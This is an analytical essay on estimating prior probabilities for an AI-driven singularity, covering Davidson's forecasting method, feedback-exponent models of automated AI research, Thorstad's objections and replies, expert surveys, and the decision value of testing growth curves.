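Suppose 1/300 gets half the weight, and 1/50 and 1/3,000 get a quarter each. The probability of 70 straight failures is 81% under 1/300, 41% under 1/50 and 98% under 1/3,000. Multiplying the weights by these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 54%, 14% and 32%, and the average chance of AGI within ten years is then 2.6%. Without this adjustment it would be 3.3%, because 1/50 would keep its full quarter of the weight even though it makes 70 failures least likely.

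The second step also makes it fairly safe to include a wild guess. If p = 1/300 and Laplace's p = 1/2 each start with half the weight, the failures reduce the weight on Laplace's value to less than 2%.

A forecaster should average the probabilities, not the waiting times. With the original weights, the average of 300, 50 and 3,000 is about 900, and p = 1/900 gives a ten-year chance of only 1%. That estimate is too low because a small chance that the problem is easy adds far more to the probability of near-term success than a large chance that it's very hard.

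Davidson's final estimate is a weighted average of this kind. It gives 30% weight each to trials measured in time, research effort and computing, and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. Davidson acknowledges setting these weights by intuition. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a plausible range of 1% to 18% for the earlier date.

### From human-level AI to a singularity

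Those figures date from March 2021, and Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI research was to AGI. He thought at the time that this made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far from AGI.

The omission now has the opposite effect. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take seconds. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI still falls short of Davidson's definition. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that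 experienced researchers can complete.

Yet the formula now gives a lower chance of AGI by 2036. With p = 1/300, the chance was 4.2% at the end of 2020 and is 2.6% at the end of 2026, because six more years have passed without AGI and fewer remain. The 2.6% would be reasonable for someone who knew only that AGI had not arrived, but anyone who knows what AI can now do should update from it. If recent progress is ten times more probable in a world that gets AGI by 2036 than in one that doesn't, the chance rises to 21%. If it's forty times more probable, the chance is a little over half. These likelihood ratios are illustrative, but the evidence since 2021 is strong enough that Davidson's published figures are now mainly of historical interest.

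A prior for AGI has to be converted into a prior for a singularity, because AGI is a level of ability and a singularity is a claim about growth. Machines could match people at every cognitive task and progress could still slow down if new ideas became harder to find quickly enough. Converting the prior means multiplying the chance of AGI by the chances of the last two steps in the earlier chain, a feedback exponent above 1 and generation times that keep falling. Each step had even odds, so Davidson's 8% becomes a 2% chance of a hyperbolic period that begins with AGI by 2036, and the updated 21% becomes about 5%. The phase-transition conjecture also needs some series that already follows the curve. If the chance of that is one in five, as assumed earlier, the 5% falls to 1%.

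Acceleration could also begin before AGI. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, since it's mostly digital, has clear measures of success and takes place inside the companies that build the tools. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this happens by 2036 without AGI in Davidson's full sense. With the same even odds for the later steps, this adds another 2.5 percentage points.

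The product also depends on how strong the hypothesis is. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Davidson and a co-author separate a weak version from a strong one and argue that the weak version has considerably better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. For instance, the claim that AI will speed up research for a while doesn't require generation times to keep falling, so its prior would be twice as high at the odds used here. But that claim couldn't be used to find a critical time.

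### A distribution on the feedback exponent

The even odds on r can come from a calculation. Suppose a forecaster accepts the equation dx/dt = kx^r but has no idea what r is. Spreading probability evenly from 0 to 2 gives a 50% chance that r exceeds 1. Spreading it from 0 to 1.2 gives 17%, and from 0 to 5 gives 80%. When the range starts at 0, the answer depends only on the upper limit, so the forecaster still has to make a judgement about r to choose that limit.

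The answer depends on the choice of variable as well. For AI that does all of its own research, Ord writes the exponent as

r = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent is above 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β is above 1. This ratio, which researchers often also call r, is the percentage growth in AI software that each 1% of growth in research effort can sustain.

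If a forecaster knows only that λ/β lies between ½ and 2, an even spread over that range gives a 67% chance of acceleration. It would be just as natural to use β/λ, which measures how much research effort must grow for each 1% of progress. This ratio also lies between ½ and 2, but an even spread over it gives a 33% chance from the same knowledge. An even spread on a logarithmic scale is a better default because it treats the two ratios alike, but the 50% it gives still depends more on the choice of scale than on anything known about AI.

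Measurements help more than a clever choice of scale. Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill with central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The data are limited, and the width of the uncertainty matters as much as the central estimate.

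A misprint shows how much the lower end of an interval can affect the resulting probability. A draft of *Rebooting the singularity* gave a 90% interval of 0.082 to 2.42 for these returns, until a reader pointed out that the lower end should be 0.82. Assuming a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the correction raises the chance of a value above 1 from 22% to 85%.

Ord's more basic objection is that the result depends mostly on the assumed form of the equation. Under dx/dt = kx^r, growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1, and any smooth distribution over r gives that value a probability of zero. The forecaster has therefore ruled out lasting exponential growth before looking at any data, although US patents have grown roughly exponentially since about 1860. The same assumption excludes dx/dt = x log x, under which growth accelerates forever without a singularity.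 Ord notes that Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the word "singularity", preferred that equation because it was hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

The form matters even among models that keep the power law. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives three different conditions for explosive growth, depending on how easily AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Chan and colleagues' central estimates. Putting the same two numbers into each condition, with computing power held fixed, gives very different exponents:

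| Can research labour replace computing power? | Exponent | With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | 1 − β + λ | 1.39, explosive |
| Partly, with labour contributing half | 1 − β + λ/2 | 0.69, slower than exponential |
| Hardly at all | 1 − β | −0.01, roughly linear |

The lower rows are only an illustration, because the estimates of λ and β come from a model without this bottleneck. But they show that r can be almost completely uncertain even when the distribution on λ and β is narrow. In the last case, an explosion would require existing ideas to speed up the discovery of new ones so much that a fixed number of human researchers could cause it without AI. That is very hard to believe, because ideas have tended to get harder to find.

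A forecaster can respond to Ord's objection by spreading probability over the equations before spreading it over r. Suppose there is an even chance that labour can easily replace computing. If it can, the corrected interval gives an 85% chance that r exceeds 1, and if it can't, the chance is close to zero. The overall chance is then about 43%. This is near the 50% from an even spread between 0 and 2, but with this method the forecaster can tell which part of the estimate to change when new evidence on computing bottlenecks appears.

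### Past predictions and stated probabilities

Another outside view uses the track record of people who predicted a date. Von Foerster's prediction that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026 has failed. From this one failure, Laplace's rule gives the next such prediction a 1/3 chance of success. Including the dates that Charlemagne and Napoleon could have calculated from the same population series, around 1100 and 1830, lowers the chance to 1/5. Adding a hypothetical forecaster for every decade since antiquity would lower it below 1%. But all of these forecasters use the same formula and series, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

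Until a singularity happens, every prediction whose date has passed must be a failure. A hundred failed dates therefore tell us little about whether one will ever happen beyond the fact that none has happened yet. The failures do count against the method that produced them. Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052 and the half-joking 2034 in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* both come from fitted hyperbolas, and the failures are a reason to trust such dates less, even for someone who expects a singularity.

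Surveys avoid this problem because they ask about the future directly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic partners, surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US economic growth of 2.5% a year, above the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), the average economist gave a 61% chance to "moderate or rapid" AI progress by 2030.

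The 2.5% figure is a median, so it doesn't show how likely explosive growth is, for which 30% a year is a common benchmark. Someone who gives a 90% chance to growth close to 2.5% and a 10% chance to growth of 30% has a median close to 2.5%. In principle, a median of 2.5% is compatible with any probability of explosive growth up to nearly a half. If 2.5% were an average instead, and the half a percentage point above 2% came entirely from a small chance of 30% growth, that chance would be 0.5/28, or about 1.8%. A survey can measure the probability of explosive growth only by asking for it, with a stated growth rate and date.

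The 61% is also hard to use because it combines the moderate and rapid scenarios, and AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks only in the rapid one. Putting 61% into the chain as the chance of AGI would therefore be a mistake. The survey also closed just before Anthropic's share of lightly supervised research work began rising from 1% to 26%, so some respondents might answer differently now.

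These surveys can still serve as a check on priors derived in other ways. Economists and people who build AI gave the same median for growth, which suggests that neither group's central expectation is explosive growth in the next few years. A forecaster whose prior gives such growth a probability above 50% needs a reason to think both groups are wrong.

Averaging is appropriate only for rival estimates of the same event by the same date, such as the chances of AGI from Davidson's reference classes. AGI and r exceeding 1 are separate steps, and a singularity requires both. Averaging the 21% and 43% from the examples above would give 32%, but multiplying them, then halving the result to account for the chance that generation times don't keep falling, gives less than 5%.

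## The case for a very low prior and the replies to it

The estimates so far put the prior for a hyperbolic period that begins by 2036 at a few percent. Thorstad argues for a very low prior, without naming a figure. He thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, at least in the version where self-improving machines rapidly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. For the sake of argument, he accepts that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

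In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) describes this growth as leading to a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad's first premise is that such a claim is extraordinary and therefore requires extraordinary evidence. Defenders of the claim therefore have to do more than show that such growth is possible.

Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior, which gives an exact meaning to the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Raising a prior of p to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of (1 − p)/p, which is 19 for a prior of 5% and 999 for a prior of one in a thousand. Several weaker findings can together provide evidence this strong. For example, three independent findings with likelihood ratios of 10 each have a combined ratio of 1,000.

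The definition also means that this premise assumes a low prior, so it can't justify one. The reasons have to come from the other four premises. A forecaster who sets a low prior because ideas get harder to find, for example, can't count that fact again as evidence against the hypothesis.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

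Thorstad's main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research productivity in this field fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because the industry put in far more labour and capital. Thorstad doubts that AI researchers would avoid this decline. They might cope better with a huge stock of existing knowledge, but the remaining ideas would be just as hard to find.

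Davidson and a co-author reply in *Rebooting the singularity* with a mathematical model of when growth can accelerate anyway. Ord sets out the core of such models, starting from a standard equation for research:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is research labour and δ is a constant. As before, λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L is fixed and β is above zero, growth is slower than exponential, as Thorstad expects. But when AI does the research, L = CA, where C is computing power, because doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Substituting CA for L gives the feedback exponent, 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ exceeds β, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

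The research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, but that period contains about 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last. If AI researchers running on the chips had done the work, each doubling could have provided 100% more labour. In Solomonoff's example, where faster computers speed up their own designers, a singularity arrives after four years. If each successive doubling takes 14% more work, the singularity is delayed only to about 4.7 years.

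This calculation favours the hypothesis by assuming that twice the labour finishes the work in half the time and that new chips cost nothing to make. Copies of one AI model also share the same training and blind spots, so the hundredth copy may contribute less than the second. On the other hand, every copy is as able as the original, while a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less able ones.

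The drug and crop figures are less relevant than they look, because drugs and crops do no research, so those fields can't offset harder problems with labour from their own products. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, but he replies that even a small decline becomes very large over many rounds of improvement. That is true, but the supply of labour compounds over the same rounds, so the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than the problems get harder. The increasing difficulty of finding ideas therefore lowers the feedback exponent, but not necessarily below 1. Measured returns to AI research are better evidence on that point than returns in other fields.

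### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The third premise is that one slow step can hold up a whole process. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to almost nothing but the last tenth can't shrink at all, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Improving AI hardware also involves mining materials, building factories and supplying energy, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

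In that example, however, the bottleneck limits the speed of progress without stopping it. If research ran ten times faster and nothing else changed, a thousandfold rise that would have taken twenty years would take two. A fixed bottleneck rules out growth that accelerates forever, but it still allows a very fast explosion. It would have to be much tighter to prevent one. If half of the work could not be sped up, for instance, research could at most double in speed.

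The fourth premise concerns resources and the laws of physics, which Thorstad expects to create obstacles for AI on any path. For example, packing more transistors onto a chip produces more heat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Some obstacles of this kind can be overcome, but finding out how will take time.

Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near them, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the maximum. A distant ceiling would also stop the growth only shortly before the projected singularity. On a hyperbola with q = 1, a quantity reaches a thousand times its present level after 99.9% of the time to the singularity, so a ceiling at that height cuts off only the last 0.1% of that time. A ceiling at three times the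 present level would cut off the last third.

Nobody knows which of these cases is more realistic. Ord points out that an explosion could stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, because of limits in silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Flaws in the AI that starts the process could also stop it early. The ceiling reply therefore works well against the claim that physics forbids an explosion, but it doesn't show that an explosion would go far. Thorstad's point about delay is harder to answer, since it is close to Ord's own argument that the time for each round of improvement can't fall to zero.

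### Intelligence and the hardware behind it

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in that period. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would need hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

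The chess and Go results depend on the scale used to measure playing strength. This is usually the Elo rating, which Ord notes is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. Every 400 points multiply those odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) uses the same point against believers in a singularity, since exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Neither side can rely on the shape of a curve without a reason to prefer one scale. Chalmers concedes that his own argument would almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure of intelligence.

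A true singularity survives this change of scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite at a certain date, so does its logarithm. But this doesn't much help anyone who expects growth to stop at a finite ceiling, since a millionfold increase in hardware adds only 6 to its base-10 logarithm.

Thorstad also invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that has risen exponentially. One such measure now is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. Ord describes the recent growth in time horizons as exponential or perhaps faster. This weakens the premise, although Ord doubts that even an infinite time horizon would show human-level intelligence, since the tasks cover a fairly narrow range.

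The more important reply is that research labour can grow without machines becoming more intelligent. If hardware improves tenfold, a company can run ten times as many AI researchers of the same ability. Ord calls this a labour explosion and sees it as a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. So the sublinearity premise counts strongly against a thousandfold rise in intelligence, but only weakly against a thousandfold rise in the amount of research.

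### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also argues that the leading defences of the hypothesis don't support its growth assumption. Chalmers argues in three steps that there will be human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any human, and then AI far beyond that. The last step depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. But Chalmers recognises that returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%.

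In support of the thesis, Chalmers suggests that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet he could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that returns will stay high over many generations. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers.

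Chalmers can answer the objection about design ability because his argument doesn't depend on intelligence. It requires only some ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. The objection about timing is much stronger, because one comparison from the 1930s and 1940s is almost no evidence that proportionality holds even over the limited number of generations Chalmers needs.

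Thorstad presents Bostrom's argument as a formula in which the growth rate of intelligence equals optimisation power (the design effort that goes into a system) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit). If a machine's design effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, then dI/dt is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic.

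Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, engineers might simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain or give AI much more to read. Thorstad considers these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough. Thorstad thinks this restates the hope for low recalcitrance without supporting it.

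Bostrom cites history to support the claim that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. If capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, the same effort adds twice as many units in each period as in the one before. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold and that intelligence grew more slowly than hardware capacity. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's formula would not give even exponential growth.

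The reply about effort is weaker than it seems, because Bloom's figure is for the effort needed for each doubling, whereas recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971 and took eighteen times the effort, so the effort per added transistor had fallen roughly 165,000-fold. With this change in effort, and with hardware in place of intelligence, the feedback exponent in Bostrom's formula falls only from 2 to about 1.8. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the gap between intelligence and hardware. That gap is a serious problem for Bostrom, whose model is about intelligence, but a smaller one for a model of research labour.

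### The dispute over a weaker hypothesis

Many defenders now rely more on a weaker claim, as *Rebooting the singularity* does. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable", but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety.

Thorstad regards this as a retreat. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview recorded in October 2025, he said that the weak hypothesis is an entirely different claim and needs its own discussion. In his view, everyone agreed until very recently that the singularity hypothesis meant accelerating growth and a break in history.

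He is right that defending the weak version does not support the strong one. But weaker definitions are not new. In 2010, Chalmers used "singularity" for an intelligence explosion whether or not anything becomes infinite, although his version still ends with machines far beyond people. In 2020, Kendiukhov defined a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. Sandberg's nine meanings of the term predate both. In his own paper, Thorstad also sets aside some weaker economic claims that, though contentious, he thinks deserve serious consideration.

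A related disagreement is about how long the growth must last. In the comments on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, one reader asked why an explosion would need more than a few days. Thorstad replied that brief acceleration produces something like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. A few sudden leaps could produce such a break, but Thorstad considers them harder to defend and a departure from the original appeal to repeated self-improvement. Much of this disagreement disappears if "sustained" refers to the size of the increase rather than its duration, so that a thousandfold rise within a week counts and a threefold rise over a century does not.

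### What makes a claim extraordinary

A claim can have a low prior because nothing like it has happened before, because it requires many assumptions to all be true, or because it conflicts with a well-tested theory. Each reason applies much more strongly to some versions of the hypothesis than to others.

Another reader of *Summary* pointed out that the world economy appears to have grown hyperbolically over the long run, so expecting the pattern to continue isn't extraordinary. The reader accepted that this doesn't imply a singularity in intelligence. But Thorstad's paper cites world population, which also grew hyperbolically for a long time and which the United Nations projected in 2019 would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Hyperbolic growth therefore has precedents, but it has hardly ever continued all the way to a break in history. A forecaster could use this record to estimate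 a first-trial probability, but would face all the difficulties of choosing a reference class.

Counting assumptions is a stronger argument against the strong version, which requires every major obstacle to be overcome repeatedly. If each of Thorstad's four obstacles had an independent 80% chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all four would be 41%. At 50% each, it would be 6%. But the obstacles overlap. Moore's law appears as evidence for three of the four, and an AI good enough to find harder ideas would probably also be better at getting around bottlenecks. Treating the obstacles as independent therefore makes the prior too low.

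A conflict with established theory would justify the lowest prior, as it does for a perpetual-motion machine. Chalmers accepts that finite energy rules out infinite speed and intelligence. But a large, finite explosion would not conflict with established theory, and standard growth theory allows one for some values of the parameters λ and β.

| Version | Rarity in the record | Number of assumptions | Conflict with theory |
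|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence becomes infinite | Lowers the prior greatly | Lowers it greatly | Reduces it almost to zero |
| Accelerating growth takes AI orders of magnitude beyond people | Lowers it | Lowers it greatly | No effect |
| AI makes AI research several times faster for some years | Lowers it slightly | Lowers it slightly | No effect |

Thorstad's principle is therefore strongest against the versions he set out to criticise. It gives little reason to set a prior below 1% for the last version in the table.

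### The burden on a forecast of constant growth

Anyone who rejects a singularity must expect some other outcome, usually that growth will stay about the same. Under the feedback equation, perfectly constant growth looks almost impossible because r would have to be exactly 1, but a practical forecast allows some variation.

Suppose that growth is now 2% a year, and that anything from 1.5% to 2.5% counts as constant. Under the feedback equation, growth will still be in that range after 20 years if r is between about 0.17 and 1.5, and in 2100 if r is between about 0.77 and 1.14. If r is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the chance that growth will be in that range is 67% after 20 years and 18% in 2100. Evidence of steady past growth, such as the patent record, should make values of r near 1 more likely. Even so, constant growth for the rest of the century is a much stronger assumption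 than constant growth for the next two decades, which is a modest one.

Thorstad's premises also count against assuming constant growth. Moore's law held steady from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort grew by about 7% a year, and another 43 years at the same pace would need another eighteenfold increase. Growth will probably slow if people have to supply all of that effort, and will speed up if AI supplies much more than enough. A forecast of constant growth to 2100 therefore also has to be argued for, because it assumes that research effort will rise at close to the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

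## How the prior decides whether a test is worth making

The priors reached so far range from about 1% to about 5%, depending on the version of the hypothesis. The forum writer who proposed the phase-transition conjecture thinks its prior justifies a check, and describes the project as very high risk and very high gain. The writer also calls it a very nice scientific problem, and people who enjoy such problems can work on it whatever the prior. A practical case for the test requires a decision that the result could change, and estimates of that decision's stakes, the test's cost and its error rates.

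### A worked example

Suppose that a government can spend $10 billion to prepare for a singularity, and that preparing averts a loss of $100 billion if one occurs within ten years. If the probability of that is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of $100p billion, so the government should prepare when p is above 10%. At a prior of 5%, it should do nothing and accept an expected loss of $5 billion.

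Now suppose the government can first check whether a series is heading for a finite-time singularity. The test detects a true case 60% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 6. With a prior of 5%, a singularity is near in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the test detects 30 of them. It also gives 95 false alarms in the other 950. Since 30 of the 125 positive results are correct, a positive result raises the probability to 24%, and the government should prepare. A negative result lowers it to 2.3%, and the government should do nothing.

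With the test, the government pays for preparation 12.5% of the time, which adds 1.25 to its expected loss, and misses a near singularity 2% of the time, which adds 2. The test reduces the expected loss from 5 to 3.25, so it is worth 1.75.

"High risk, high gain" is a fair description of these figures. The test has a one-in-eight chance of a positive result, in which case preparing replaces an expected loss of 24 with a cost of 10, saving 14 on average. If the result is negative, the government does what it would have done without the test. The average saving from testing is therefore one-eighth of 14, or 1.75. Even after a positive result, there is a 76% chance that the alarm is false and the government prepares unnecessarily.

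### Good's theorem and its conditions

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after seeing the result:

V = Σ P(e) × max U(a|e) − max U(a)

Here e is a possible result of the test and a is an available action. U(a) is the action's expected utility without the test, U(a|e) is its expected utility after result e, and "max" selects the best action. In the example, the first term is −3.25 and the second is −5. A test is worth making if V is greater than the test's cost.

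I. J. Good proved in 1967 that V is never negative. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces its forerunners to the 1920s. Someone who has seen a result can always ignore it, so choosing the best action for each result must do at least as well, on average, as choosing one action for all of them. V is above zero only if some possible result would change the choice.

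Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out what the theorem assumes:

- The test is free. If it isn't, its cost comes off V.
- Making the test changes neither the facts nor the options. Skyrms illustrates a failure with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it.
- The decision-maker is certain to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action.

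The last assumption is doubtful here, because the people who fit the curves don't decide government policy. Anyone who isn't persuaded by what AI can already do may not be persuaded by a graph either. If a positive result had only a one-in-ten chance of changing policy, the test in the example would be worth 0.175 instead of 1.75.

Publishing a result could also change what happens. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. News that a singularity was six years away might have a similar effect by persuading each team that it had no time for caution. The theorem covers one decision-maker who learns something privately, so it doesn't show that publishing a forecast is harmless.

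Philosophers have found other exceptions. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who rationally avoids a free plot summary because it would spoil a crime novel. An exception more relevant to growth curves appears in *Can free evidence be bad?*, where Bradley and Steele (2016) show that the theorem doesn't extend to people whose probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers, at least under the plausible decision rules for handling ranges. Davidson's range for AGI by 2036, for example, was 1% to 18%. A range like that for a singularity would include the 10% threshold, so anyone who held it would need a further rule for choosing an action.

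### Which priors make the test useful

For a prior p below 10%, the test in the example is worth 55p − 1. Above 10%, the government would prepare without a test, so the benefit comes from negative results that save it the expense of preparing, and the test is worth 9 − 45p. The last column of the table shows the value of a test that never makes mistakes.

| Prior | After a positive result | After a negative result | Value of the test | Value of a perfect test |
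|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.4% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3% | 16% | 1.4% | 0.65 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 24% | 2.3% | 1.75 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 40% | 4.7% | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 15% | 51% | 7.3% | 2.25 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 0 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 72% | 16% | 0 | 7.0 |

The test is worth making only if its result could change which action the government favours, and the government has no reason to favour either action when the probability is exactly 10%. The test is therefore worth nothing if the prior is below about 1.8%, because even a positive result leaves the probability under 10%, or if the prior is above 20%, because even a negative result leaves it over 10%. The test's value peaks at 4.5 when the prior is exactly 10%.

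Doctors face the same problem. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a "testing" threshold for the probability of disease, below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which a doctor should treat without testing.

The more the test costs, the narrower the range of priors for which it is worth making. A test that costs 1 is worth making only for priors between 3.6% and 17.8%, and one that costs 3 only for priors between 7.3% and 13.3%. At a prior of 3%, the test has a value of 0.65, so it is worth making if it costs 0.5 but not if it costs 1. If the units are billions of dollars, that value is $650 million, far more than it costs to fit curves to public data. The cost would matter for an expensive test, such as a long programme of experiments on how quickly AI can improve itself.

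Larger stakes lower the range of priors for which the test is useful. If a near singularity would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for preparing falls to 1%, and the test is useful for priors between about 0.17% and 2.2%. At a prior of 1%, where the test had been worthless, it is now worth almost 5. At 5% it becomes worthless, because the government should prepare whatever the result. The importance of a singularity therefore doesn't guarantee that a 5% chance justifies a test, since with high enough stakes the government should prepare without one.

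People at opposite ends of a dispute may therefore benefit least from evidence about it. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compared two groups of 11 people who had spent eight weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics ended with a median of 0.12% and the concerned group with 20%. If these were their priors for the singularity in the original example, a positive result would raise the sceptics' probability only to 0.7%, and a negative one would lower the concerned group's only to 10%. Neither group would gain anything from the test. It would be most useful to someone with a prior near 10%, but there may be hardly anyone like that in either group.

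### How good a test to expect

The 60% detection rate is generous, because it assumes that a coming singularity has usually left a mark on some measurable series by now. The earlier estimates put the chance of that at only one in five. If the test detects the curve 60% of the time when it is there, and gives a positive result 10% of the time when it isn't, it detects a coming singularity only 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 6 to 2. At a prior of 5%, a positive result raises the probability to just 9.5%, and the test is worth nothing. It is useful only for priors between 5.3% and 11.1%, and its value peaks at only 0.9. Searching many quantities for one that fits would add false alarms and weaken the test further.

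Experience with forecasting questions also suggests that a test would change beliefs only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute asked eight highly skilled forecasters how much the answers to various questions would change their beliefs about human extinction from AI by 2100. On a scale where 100% is the most informative a question could be, the best question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. The most popular questions on two forecasting platforms all scored below 0.3%. The sample is small, and extinction is a different outcome from a singularity. The scale also measures changes in belief, which have no practical value unless they change a decision. Still, if a question about mass deaths scores only 6%, a good fit to a growth curve seems unlikely to change beliefs much.

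Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that analysts undervalue tests when they treat a graded result as a yes or no. A curve's fit is graded, for example, because it can be good or extraordinarily good. Suppose that the original test gives an exceptionally strong positive result in 10% of true cases and 0.5% of false ones. At a prior of 1%, that result would raise the probability to 17%, and the test would be worth about 0.04 instead of nothing. If the units are billions of dollars, that's $40 million, enough to justify a modest study even at a prior that seemed too low. The limits on which priors make the test worthwhile are therefore less strict than the table suggests.

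### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Advocates of testing could exploit a well-known weakness of expected-utility reasoning by arguing that a singularity could destroy or transform everything people value, so even a one-in-a-million chance of one would justify any test.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of argument in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger tells Pascal that he has magical powers and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal gives this a chance of one in 10 quadrillion and values the wallet at one happy day. His expected gain is almost 100 days, so he hands over the wallet. Assigning a lower probability doesn't solve the problem because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, a few extra symbols can describe a vastly larger number, so the promised reward can grow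 much faster than its probability shrinks.

The value of a test has a limit that doesn't depend on the stakes. In the worked example, the government can always prepare without testing, at a cost of 10. A test can save it at most that 10, so even a perfect test can't be worth more, whether the potential loss is a hundred or a trillion. Enormous stakes can justify paying something to test a very unlikely hypothesis, but not more than the preparation would cost.

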